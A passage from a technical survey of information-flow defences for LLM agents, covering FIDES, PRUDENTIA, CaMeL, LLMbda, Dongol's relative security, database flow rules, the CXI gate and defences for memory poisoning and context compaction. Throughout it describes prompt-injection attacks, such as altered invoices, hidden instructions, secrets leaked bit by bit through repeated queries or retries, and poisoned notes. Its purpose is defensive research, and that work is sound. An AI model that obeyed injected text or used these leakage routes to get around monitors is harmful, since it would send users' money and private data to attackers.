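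The policy consists of the types in the library and the capabilities that the developer grants. A compiler can enforce a policy but can't check whether it is the right one. If a programmer adds a convenience function of type `Bib -> Trusted Bib` to the bibliography library, the agent can invent entries again, and all its code will still pass the type check.

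## Labels tracked while the agent runs

A compiler can check code before it runs, but it can't check an email that the code hasn't fetched yet. ELBA leaves such data to LIO, which checks labels during the run. An agent can use labels the same way without typed code. Costa and colleagues built FIDES by adding labels to the ordinary agent loop, with a monitor that checks them just before each tool call.

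### What FIDES does on each pass

FIDES keeps one label for the conversation as a whole, which starts at trusted and public. Each pass of the loop then works like this:

```
1  reply = model(history, tools)
2  name, args = parse(reply); replace variable names in args with stored values
3  if the labels of the request and of args break the policy for name: refuse
4  result = tools[name](args)
5  label result: request ⊔ args ⊔ whatever data the tool read
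6  for each field of result whose label is not at or below the conversation's:
7      store the field with its label, and put a variable name in its place
8  history = history + [reply, result]
```

The request on line 1 gets the conversation's label, because the model has just read the whole conversation. An argument the model writes out gets that label too, while an argument that comes from a variable keeps the variable's label. If a tool writes to a file, the file gets the label from line 5, so an attacker's text is still labeled untrusted when the agent reads the file the next day.

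Without lines 6 and 7, the supplier's email would enter the history in full and make the conversation untrusted. The conversation would stay untrusted because the loop sends the model the whole history on every pass. If the employee then asked for a meeting room for something unrelated to the supplier, the resulting booking request would also be untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted requests would block it. This is label creep, and it gets worse the longer a conversation lasts. Estimating which inputs the model used can slow label creep, but FIDES hides the untrusted text instead.

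Line 6 handles each field of an email separately. The planner may read the sender's address and the arrival time because the company's mail server can verify them. It sees only variable names in place of the subject and body, but can have the body summarised and sent on, as in the dual-LLM pattern. Unlike SPA, FIDES can set a separate limit for each of a tool's arguments, so a policy can require a trusted address and still allow the untrusted summary.

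The planner may also read a variable's contents. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the planner continues as it would in an ordinary labelled loop.

### How much a typed answer can carry

FIDES can make exceptions for short answers from the quarantined model, such as yes or no, because each answer's label includes its type. The types form their own lattice, with yes/no at the bottom, a choice from a list above it, and free text at the top.

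What matters is how many different answers a type allows. A type with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of twelve tools | 12 | 3.6 |
| A ten-digit account number | 10¹⁰ | 33.2 |
| 100 characters of plain text | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |

Together, 20 yes/no answers have about a million possible combinations. If the quarantined model checks 20 emails for meeting requests, an attacker who wrote all of them could choose any of these combinations. The harm in this task would be small, because the worst outcome is 20 false meetings.

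The same bits are more dangerous if the planner recombines them. It could send 34 yes/no queries about the altered invoice, work out the account number from the answers, and write the number into `send_payment` itself. Each answer would pass a policy that accepts yes/no values. The join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label, so the label doesn't record whether the planner has received one answer or 34. To limit the total, a policy would have to count the answers. A sensible planner has little reason to do this, but one that keeps trying different calls until the policy allows one might find this method.

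The limit must also be enforced while the quarantined model writes its answer. Constrained decoding does this by letting the model choose only tokens that fit the type. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their benchmark runs because few of the tasks needed it.

### The policies and what they stopped

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential call only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. The other allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The second policy does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent can only send people data they were already allowed to read.

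The confidentiality guarantee is explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover what the choice of calls may reveal. FIDES' version of the definition also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing and network packet size.

For AgentDojo, the researchers applied a looser version of the rule for consequential calls to `send_money`, checking the request but ignoring the arguments. An agent under that policy would pay the altered invoice, because a planner that had never seen the email would make the request, and nothing would check where the account number came from. The stricter version, which also checks the arguments, would block the payment. The researchers tightened the rule about recipients so that it also refused messages containing untrusted links, since opening a link can send data to whoever runs the site.

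With these policies on, the percentages of tasks completed without attacks were:

| Agent | Model | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected loop | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Labelled loop, nothing hidden | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Unprotected loop | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
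| Labelled loop, nothing hidden | o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

With GPT-4o, FIDES therefore completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the labelled loop, and with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, 16 more. It did worse than the loop only on travel tasks. Many of these need only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data doesn't help with them, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES nearly matched the loop on travel.

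Some of the completed tasks are less impressive than they look. In one banking task, the user wants her password changed if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, so GPT-4o used only the amounts, classed a large payment as suspicious, and changed the password. The monitor allowed the change because the model had not read the descriptions, which should have determined whether any transaction was suspicious.

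FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark that broke its policies. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks, all in Slack, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them and concluded that none was a real injection. In general, they did not count an attack as successful if the monitor refused the agent's request for a forbidden tool, if the policies permitted what the attack did, or if the attack only changed the wording of an answer. They had also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test the monitor, but it made the labels correct by construction, whereas a company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

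### Asking the user less often

These completion rates treat each refusal as final, although the agent could have asked the employee for permission. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this makes labels look worse than they are. Many real agents already ask the user to approve consequential calls. The usual comparison gives the unprotected agent all the approvals it needs without counting them, but allows the protected agent none.

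They propose measuring the approvals directly. An agent needs one approval for each call that it can't show to comply with the policy, and

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals each) / (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share that the agent completes entirely by itself. They also add up the approvals over all completed tasks. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the figures were:

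| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled loop, user approves every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labelled loop | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

PRUDENTIA is an agent built on FIDES, with the same monitor but a planner that has access to the labels and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the planner must state why it needs to and which calls it plans to make afterwards. This helps because FIDES' planner sometimes opens a variable it could have passed along unread, and then can't finish the task without help.

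The planner can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents when opening it. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call. If the planner reads the email without the user's endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and she has to approve all ten calls. If she endorses the email, the conversation stays trusted and the agent does all ten jobs after asking her once. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, with similar completion rates of 73.2% and 75.7% respectively.

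Asking for fewer approvals also gives the employee fewer chances to notice an attack. The endorsement covers the whole email, including any sentence in white type. With ten separate approvals, the employee might have noticed an eleventh request that made no sense, but after the endorsement the agent carries that request out without asking. The experiments could not measure this, because they counted approvals on runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every call on a completed task. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the questions to future work, but suggest showing the user the labels and the source of the data. They chose not to offer an equivalent endorsement for secrets, because whether to release a secret depends on who will receive it.

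PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites containing planted instructions. Depending on the model and site, between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. WASP is an easy case for this design because its two legitimate tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one, don't require the agent to read what other people wrote.

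### Labels in commercial software

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article for developers, describes how the company has begun to build these ideas into products. Most of the work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. MCP already has fields for extra information, which a server can use to label its results and publish a policy for each tool. Software that doesn't use labels can ignore them.

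A policy there can allow an action, deny it or ask the user. In one example, an agent tries to post a message in a Teams channel. The policy allows it if the agent made the decision in a trusted context. Otherwise, the policy engine fetches the list of channel members and compares it with the people allowed to read the message. If every member is allowed to read it, the message goes out. If not, the user gets a question that lists who would gain access to the information.

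The monitor can catch honest mistakes as well as attacks. In another of the article's examples, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply by itself. It can't even send him "I'll get back to you", because the label depends on what the model has read.

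GitHub's MCP server can now label its results. It marks anything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and anything from a private one as private and trusted. These labels are enough to stop a known attack in which a stranger posts a request in a public repository and the agent answers it there with data from a private one. But the server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, including text that an employee copied in from an outsider.

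Support for tracking labels is still partial. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that keeps a single label for the whole conversation, but it covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework can also hide untrusted results in variables. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers without them, but somebody has to describe the format of each tool's output, write a function that works out its labels, and write or choose a policy. Defaults based on hints that MCP servers already publish take less work. For instance, a read-only tool confined to a closed system can always run, while one that reaches the open web can run only if its arguments are public, since a search query can reveal a secret.

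### The branch not taken

A monitor raises labels only in response to lines that run, so it can miss a secret revealed by a skipped assignment. Fenton's program leaked information about a bank balance this way. When the balance was high, the program skipped the assignment to `low`, so the monitor left both `low` and `rich` public, even though `rich` showed that the balance was high. A static analyser would have caught the leak because it checks the program's whole text, including assignments that don't run.

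CaMeL's interpreter has the same gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) closes it with a rule usually called no-sensitive-upgrade. While a program is acting on a secret condition, it may not change anything that has a public label. The monitor therefore stops Fenton's program at the assignment to `low` when the balance is 5,000.

The missing email still reveals that one answer, but under the new rule the first forbidden assignment ends the run, so the program can't go on to leak the next bit. Under the old monitor, a program could leak an account number bit by bit and send out all ten digits in a single run. A slower leak is still possible if the partner sees messages as they go out. A program could count up from zero, sending a message at each step, and attempt the forbidden assignment when the count reaches the secret. For a six-digit number, that could take a million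 messages.

The rule also stops some harmless programs. If Fenton's program overwrote `low` immediately after line 2 and never used the old value, nothing could leak through `low`, but the monitor would still stop the run.

In an agent, the conversation with the model can play the part of `low`. Garby and colleagues give an example that amounts to this:

```
1  tell the model "Remember this value: x = false"
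2  if secret: tell the model "Set x = true"
3  ask the model for the value of x
```

If `secret` is false, line 2 adds nothing, the conversation stays public, and the model's answer is public too, even though it reveals the secret. LLMbda gives the conversation its own label and applies the same rule to it, so when `secret` is true, the run stops before the message on line 2 is sent.

The condition is written down here, but in an ordinary agent loop it often isn't. Suppose the employee tells her agent to look up Acme's balance and add a line to an internal notes file if the balance is above 10,000. The model compares the numbers and makes no call if the balance is low, so an analyser has no skipped line of code to read. FIDES still protects the rest of that conversation, because the conversation's label depends on what the model has read, not on what it then did. But the notes file becomes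 secret only if the agent writes the line. Otherwise the file stays public, and an agent that opens it the next day can tell a trading partner that there is no note about Acme.

Denning's fix was to have the compiler raise the label on both branches. To do the same for this agent, the monitor would have to assume that the model could have called any of its tools, and label everything those tools can write to as secret as soon as the agent reads one secret. Under no-sensitive-upgrade, the monitor would instead have to refuse every write to public data after the agent reads a secret, which is close to the restriction that Costa and colleagues rejected as too severe. When the planner writes its whole program in advance, as in CaMeL, the branches can at least be inspected.

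### A language for conversations

LLMbda is a calculus, a programming language small enough to prove things about. It adds conversations with a model to a standard core language for building and applying functions. One operation sends the model some text, adds the text and the reply to the conversation, and reads the reply as data or as more code. Another runs a side conversation and then discards it. A third empties the conversation. A program can combine these operations to get a quarantined model.

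Every value has a label, and so does the program's current position. Code that the model writes runs at the label of the conversation it came from. If the conversation contains a stranger's email, everything the code computes is untrusted, including anything it tries to endorse. An attacker who gets the model to write an endorsement gains nothing, unless an earlier endorsement has already marked the attacker's text as trusted.

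The position label also makes it easy to get endorsements wrong. Suppose a program should accept only a few fixed answers from an email. In LLMbda, checking that the answer is on the list and then endorsing it has no effect, because the check reads an untrusted value and so everything inside the branch is untrusted. The program has to endorse a copy first, test the copy, and pass it on only if it is on the list. Otherwise it passes on the original, which is still untrusted. With n answers on the list, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits.

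The main theorem is a version of noninterference for programs that get random replies from a model. Take two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome q in each case. Either set may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(q) such that

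μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, and the sum of all ω(q) is at most 1

Suppose the program answers "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time when the balance is high. When the balance is low, it answers "yes" 30% of the time and otherwise stops without an answer. The theorem allows this because the high-balance probabilities can serve as ω. It would not allow the program to answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time when the balance is low, because ω would then have to be at least 70% for each answer, a total of at least 140%.

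If both runs always finish, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. If either run sometimes doesn't finish, half the total difference between the two sets is at most the average of the runs' chances of not finishing. For example, if those chances are 2% and 4%, the limit is 3 percentage points.

The theorem makes an exception for stopped runs, because the monitor prevents leaks by stopping runs. To hide that it stopped Fenton's program at a balance of 5,000, the monitor would also have to stop the program at a balance of 15,000, even though that run never reaches the forbidden assignment.

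The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see. This version never touches the hidden data, so it behaves the same from both starting points. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, because it does less computation, so its probabilities can serve as ω. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean and also proved that their interpreter follows the language's definition. They found that in CaMeL, which has no such proof, inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value trusted.

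### Retrying without a leak

The exception for stopped runs is small only if the system doesn't retry after a run stops. CaMeL does retry, and it doesn't track labels across attempts, so each new program starts with clean labels even though the secret may have determined whether the last one failed. At one bit per attempt, 34 attempts are enough to leak a ten-digit account number. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

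Moving the loop inside LLMbda closes the leak. But a failed attempt that had read an untrusted file would then make the next attempt untrusted too, and the agent could no longer do anything that requires trust. Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, therefore first tests its program on an invented bank account, where reading any file returns the same placeholder text and payments do nothing. Errors there reveal nothing about the real data, so the planner can correct its code as often as it needs to before writing a final version for the real account.

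Practice runs also keep the agent from paying a bill twice when a program fails just after the first payment. But they do not reproduce label errors, so the monitor may still stop the final version halfway through.

### Two successful attacks in 1,296

Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. They also reran CaMeL with two of those models, with its policy checks on and off. Each of the 16 tasks ran three times, so the largest possible score without attacks is 48:

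| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | not run | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | not run | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | not run | 18 |

RANDORI with its checks always on did about as well as CaMeL with no checks. There were only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. The small differences therefore aren't meaningful, but the drop to 18 is probably real.

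Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed a tool or a file that a program written for the user's task would never contain, so planning in advance would normally have defeated it without any labels. The other 423 runs are the ones that test the labels, and both successful attacks were among them. In both, the user wanted the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This is the benchmark's closest match to the altered invoice. The planner, GPT-5.2, had endorsed the file's contents in advance, as the task required. Without that endorsement, the monitor blocks the attack, but it also blocks the payment when the file has not been altered.

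Without its checks, CaMeL let an attacker pick any action, even though the plan was complete before the agent read any untrusted data. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which tool ran.

RANDORI's policies are also looser than CaMeL's, which explains some of its lead over CaMeL when the checks are on. They require a trusted recipient for an immediate payment, but only a trusted amount for a scheduled one. If the employee names the amount herself and asks the agent to schedule the payment for Friday, the policy allows the altered account number without anyone endorsing it.

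## What has to be checked at run time

Noninterference rules out useful agents such as the meeting assistant, so judging a monitor fairly requires a different standard. Dongol works out what the agent would reveal if its model ignored every injected instruction, and counts anything beyond that as a leak.

### The same agent without the injections

Dongol's definition of relative security compares two agents that have the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner wrote before any untrusted text arrived. In the real agent, the attacker chooses which text the model obeys and when. In the reference agent, the model does its ordinary work, such as summarising, but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if injected text cannot make it reveal anything that the reference agent would not.

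To make this exact, let s be the private data and e the attacker's emails, and let real(s, e) and ref(s, e) be what the attacker sees from each agent. For any two values s₁ and s₂, relative security requires that

if real(s₁, e) ≠ real(s₂, e) for some e, then ref(s₁, e′) ≠ ref(s₂, e′) for some e′

If an attacker can tell two secrets apart using an injection, the attacker must also be able to tell them apart using emails that contain no injection. Those emails can be different from the ones that carried the injection.

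This is why the meeting assistant passes. Suppose the attacker's email contains only the instruction "send your calendar" instead of a meeting request, and the model obeys. The attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed. Now suppose the assistant has access to a private reset code from another task, and the attacker adds an instruction to include it. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so the assistant fails.

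Because the definition allows a choice of other emails, it sometimes passes an agent that leaks too much. Suppose an agent is meant to reply only "right" or "wrong" to anyone who guesses a six-digit code, but an injection makes it send the whole code. With the reference agent, an attacker can also tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so the real agent passes. Yet the attacker has learned from one email what could otherwise take nearly a million guesses. The agent fails Dongol's stricter version of the definition, in which e′ may depend on e but not on the secrets.

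### Revoking tools before the email arrives

In another of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the web address. The monitor can prevent this by revoking the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The agent can still complete the user's task, because the plan never fetches a page.

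Dongol calls this a fence and proves that it works for every plan. Let R be the set of tools that the monitor revokes at the first untrusted read. The agent is relatively secure if injected instructions can call only tools in R and nothing later restores a tool in R. The proof also assumes that:

- each injected instruction produces a single call;
- the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't look at a secret or at the monitor's answers to decide whether to obey;
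- the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused calls;
- the run ends or, if it doesn't, the model does not keep obeying injections for ever.

The monitor blocks every injected call, so the call changes nothing that the attacker can see. The reference agent can wait during the blocked call, and then both agents take the next step of the plan.

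The timing of the fence matters. Suppose the plan itself tells the monitor when to revoke `send_email`:

| Order of steps | What an injected `send_email` could carry |
|---|---|
| Read the email, look up the account number, revoke | The account number |
| Read the email, revoke, look up the account number | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Revoke, read the email, look up the account number | Nothing, because the monitor refuses the call |

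Relative security comes from research on processors that run instructions ahead of time, where a barrier just before the leaking code can be enough. But in an agent, an injection adds a new leaking call, which the model may make at any point after reading the injected text, so the barrier has to be in place before that text reaches the model.

A fence doesn't suit the supplier task, because the agent has to send the summary after reading the email. Relative security doesn't measure the loss of the sending tool, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tool. A separate test is needed to check whether the agent still completes its tasks.

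### Approving a tool or an exact call

A user's approval can let an agent use a tool after untrusted text has arrived. Suppose the agent reads an email and the user approves a reply. If her approval means "you may send one message", an injected instruction can make the model send private data to the attacker first. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses the reply she wanted.

If she approves the exact recipient and text, an injected call gets through only if it matches them. Dongol proves that the attacker then receives only approved replies, provided that injections can only request emails and the model eventually stops obeying them. An attacker who can time the messages can still learn a little, because if the private data happens to match the approved reply, the injected call passes and the reply leaves one step early.

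The proofs cover 25 small example agents and take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Claude models helped write them, and Isabelle checked them.

The theory does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, as in the ordinary agent loop. Such an agent has no plan before it reads untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. A developer can still put a fence in that loop, and the monitor will refuse the revoked tools, but Dongol's theorem doesn't apply. The theory also doesn't cover injections that cause harm without revealing anything. With the altered invoice, for example, the attacker gets the money without needing to learn any secret.

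### Facts that exist only during the run

Even when there is a complete plan, some of what a monitor needs to know does not exist until the plan runs. ELBA's file library, for example, has to wait for the run to find out where a path really leads. Five other facts cause more trouble:

| Fact | What checks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which records a result came from | The database | While it runs the query |
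| Who will receive a message | A gate in front of the tool | Once every argument has its final value |
| Which tools the agent may use now | The runtime monitor | At every call |
| Whether an approval still applies | The program that stores the conversation | Before it grants new permissions |
| Where a stored note came from | The monitor of the agent's memory | When the agent writes the note and when it acts on it |

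### Which records a result came from

Suppose an agent prepares a tax return by copying data from a table of receipts into a table of deductible expenses. US law lets taxpayers deduct only 50% of the cost of a business meal. Static analysis of the agent's query can show that it copies data between the two tables, but whether a particular expense came from a meal receipt depends on the rows in the receipts table when the query runs. Access control can't enforce the limit either, because the agent has to read every receipt.

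Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, a paper written with Eugene Wu, moves the check into the database. A rule names a source table, a destination table, and a condition that links each new row to the rows it came from. For the altered invoice, a company could write:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Suppliers SINK Payments
CONSTRAINT Suppliers.account = Payments.account
ON FAIL KILL
```

Any query that adds a payment must then read the supplier table, and the account number must match the supplier record used to produce that payment. Otherwise the database aborts the query. This blocks queries that contain the attacker's number and queries that contain the right number without having read it from the supplier's record, but it doesn't block a query that pays the wrong supplier using the account number in that supplier's record.

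Recording exactly which rows contributed to every result can make a query from 20% to 10,000 times slower. Summers' system avoids this by rewriting the query so that the database tests the condition as it computes the result. This added almost no overhead on five database engines. In an example from DAPLab, the Columbia University group that develops the system, adding a rule increased a query's running time from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds.

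The rules also have to give the same answer however the database runs the query. In one of Summers' examples, one way of running a query combined four inputs and an equivalent way combined three, so a rule that counted inputs could pass under one and fail under the other. To prevent this, the rules refer to a standard list of the row combinations behind each result.

DAPLab also asked two frontier models to enforce the limit on meals. For each of ten queries, five of which broke the rule, the models saw the policy, the query and its results. Neither model was right more than half the time, and GPT 5.5 reached half by rejecting every query. The sample is tiny, but part of the problem would remain with a larger one, because the models could not see which rows each result came from.

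A rule may still call a model for a judgement, such as whether a receipt describes a meal. *Environment Steering* (2026) notes that only this judgement is uncertain and the rest of the check stays deterministic. A bigger limitation is that each rule covers a single query. If the agent copies receipts into a temporary table and then copies that table into the expenses, the rule no longer connects the expenses to the original receipts. DAPLab is working on this.

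### The recipient and the rest of the call

A plan may contain `send_email(contact, summary)` without giving the value of `contact`. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) puts a gate, called CXI, at the last point before a call takes effect. The gate first writes the whole request in a standard form, with the actual recipient and all other arguments filled in, and then makes three checks.

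The first check is whether each sensitive argument has a legitimate source. Text that an attacker could have written may fill such an argument only if trusted code has validated the value and released it for that argument. For instance, an error log may supply the path of the file that failed, but its text can't determine which tool runs or whether the change is marked as approved. In the supplier story, an address in the email can appear in the summary, but it can't become the recipient.

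An email could lead the model to choose a valid tool name from the company's list, so CXI considers whatever influenced the choice as well as the characters of the argument. With open models, it generates each sensitive argument separately, from a prompt that contains only material allowed to influence that argument. With models available only through a provider's interface, it gives the argument-writing step only such material, but it cannot inspect what happens inside the model.

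The second check applies when an argument is itself an instruction, such as a database query or an edit to source code. The gate determines what the instruction would do in the current state of the system, and trusted code has to authorise that exact effect. If the files change after an edit is authorised, the same edit needs a new authorisation.

The third check is whether the call should happen at all. The gate requires a single-use permission and records when the agent uses it. A hijacked model in ELBA could pay the right supplier ten times, but with CXI the second payment would need a second permission. All three checks refer to the same written request, so changing the recipient after the checks makes the call fail.

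Santos-Grueiro tested partial versions of the gate on 20 hand-picked attacks. One that tracked only where arguments came from stopped 12, one that checked each argument but kept no record of spent permissions stopped 10, and the full gate stopped all 20. Because the attacks were hand-picked, the results show that the checks catch different faults, but not how common each fault is. In 400 runs on code repositories, no unauthorised call got through and the agents completed 231 tasks. Of the rest, 73 runs failed because the program could not parse the model's output, and 61 because the gate had no authorisation for the effect.

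### Tools that appear or come back

An analysis of an agent's tools covers only the tools it examined, but an administrator can connect a new tool server the next day. CXI refuses any tool that its policy does not describe, and it ties each permission to a particular version of the code that connects to the tool. This keeps unknown tools out, but someone still has to consider what a new tool could do in combination with the others. Dongol's summarising agent is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages. With both tools, it can read an injected instruction and then send the account number to the attacker.

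Permission to use a familiar tool can also change during the run. Dongol describes an agent that each day reads a confidential report, posts it to an internal workspace, reads an email and shows the email to the user. Reading the report restores the agent's tools, and reading the email revokes them. On the second day, reading the new report restores `send_email` while the first day's email is still in the model's context. The model then follows the instructions in the old email and sends the new report to the attacker.

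The monitor followed its rule correctly, but the rule did not account for what the model could still read. Dongol's repair restores tools only when the program starts a fresh session that clears the earlier emails from the model's context. The new session must also clear anything else the model has kept from those emails.

### An approval after the conversation is summarised

Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. The program then has a model summarize the conversation and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how compaction affects permissions, using Progent, a system in which a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls and ordinary code enforces the list.

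Progent treats the latest user message as the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the program inserted the summary as a user message. A system like Progent would therefore treat the summary as the user's own words.

In one experiment, a user states her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which contains a different account number but no instructions. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, she asks the agent to pay the rent. When one model derived permissions from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. A stronger model's permissions allowed it in 59% of cases. Neither model's permissions allowed it when derived from the user's own messages.

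Fei and colleagues had Progent write new permissions for each request. Progent usually writes them once per session, which keeps the summary out but makes the agent less useful. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with fixed permissions and in 41 of 60 with new permissions for each request.

A better summariser would not solve the problem. Let p_genuine and p_forged be the probabilities that a text-reading system permits a payment to the account in a genuine record and in a forged one. Fei and colleagues prove that

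p_genuine − p_forged ≤ d

where d measures how well any test could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If d is 0.05 and the system accepts 95% of genuine accounts, it must accept at least 90% of forged ones. An injected instruction is easy to recognise because ordinary records don't give orders to a model. Two recent models flagged such instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But an account number in a rent notice looks like any other account number.

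The repair keeps the user's words separate from the summary. When a message arrives, the program attaches a cryptographic tag that the agent cannot forge. At compaction, trusted code copies all the tagged messages word for word and seals the list in order. Before new permissions are derived, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the gate permits no calls. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old approval or dropping the message in which the user cancelled it. The agent still reads the summary, but the summary no longer affects what the agent may do.

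In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs where the agent read the summary, the gate reduced successful attacks from seven to none. The agent also completed 13 tasks, up from 9, and the checks took less than half a millisecond per request. In October 2026, OpenAI made a related change to Codex's reviewer, which now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built a simple version of this rule and found that an attacker could still bypass it by replaying messages through a file the agent can edit.

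The gate can't detect that the invoice was altered, because the employee never stated an account number. The program again has to distinguish a forged record from a genuine one, which would require something like a signature from a trusted source.

### Notes the agent wrote itself

Some agents keep notes between conversations. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an example in which an agent reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds its note and sends the list.

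*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same danger, in which outside text saved to memory later looks like the user's history or a confirmed procedure. FIDES and SPA avoid it for values they store with a label. But an agent may lose the label when it rewrites a page as a note, and reading the note later won't reveal its source.

Louck's monitor therefore records the origin when the agent writes the note. It determines the origin from the channel the text came through, never from its wording. A note that draws on a web page gets the same low status as the page, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received text from the page. When the agent later tries to pay or send something based on such a note, the monitor allows it only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user gives a fresh, single-use approval of the exact action.

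For the altered invoice, the two sources could be the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. If a clerk had updated the register from an earlier fraudulent email, the register alone would no longer be enough to let the payment through. Ten copies of the same web page would not count as confirmation.

Louck checked the design with a program that explored all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three notes and up to two sessions. In a benchmark with eight frontier models, rival defences let through up to 68% of attacks that disguised a note's origin, and Louck's let through none. The guarantee depends on labelling each channel correctly. The bank's messages and the register are not independent if both pass through a mailbox that the attacker controls.

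### When a label is only probable

A monitor often can't determine whether a label is right. For example, a company may use a classifier to decide which of its files are sensitive, and the classifier makes mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can directly use the probability that a label is right.

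In their example, an agent removes private details from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 90% and file B with probability 20%. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The outgoing file is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction failed. If these events were independent, the risk would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%

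But they may not be. The redaction tool might fail only on sensitive files, and only when B is harmless. The worst case is then

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 30%

A company that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would allow this transfer under the first calculation and block it under the second. Assuming independence can cause a much larger error. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, the first calculation squares the tool's 10% failure rate to get 1%, although a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

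Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each new event. The researchers' method considers events only singly and in pairs. This shortcut can make the monitor overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimate it. On 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs, the method blocked every transfer whose exact worst-case risk reached the limit, and at least 98% of the transfers it blocked were in this group. The calculation took an average of 0.2 seconds for the shell commands and 0.3 seconds for the agent runs. A simulation that assumed the events were independent missed between 4% and 17% of the risky shell sequences, even when it used the highest value allowed for each probability.

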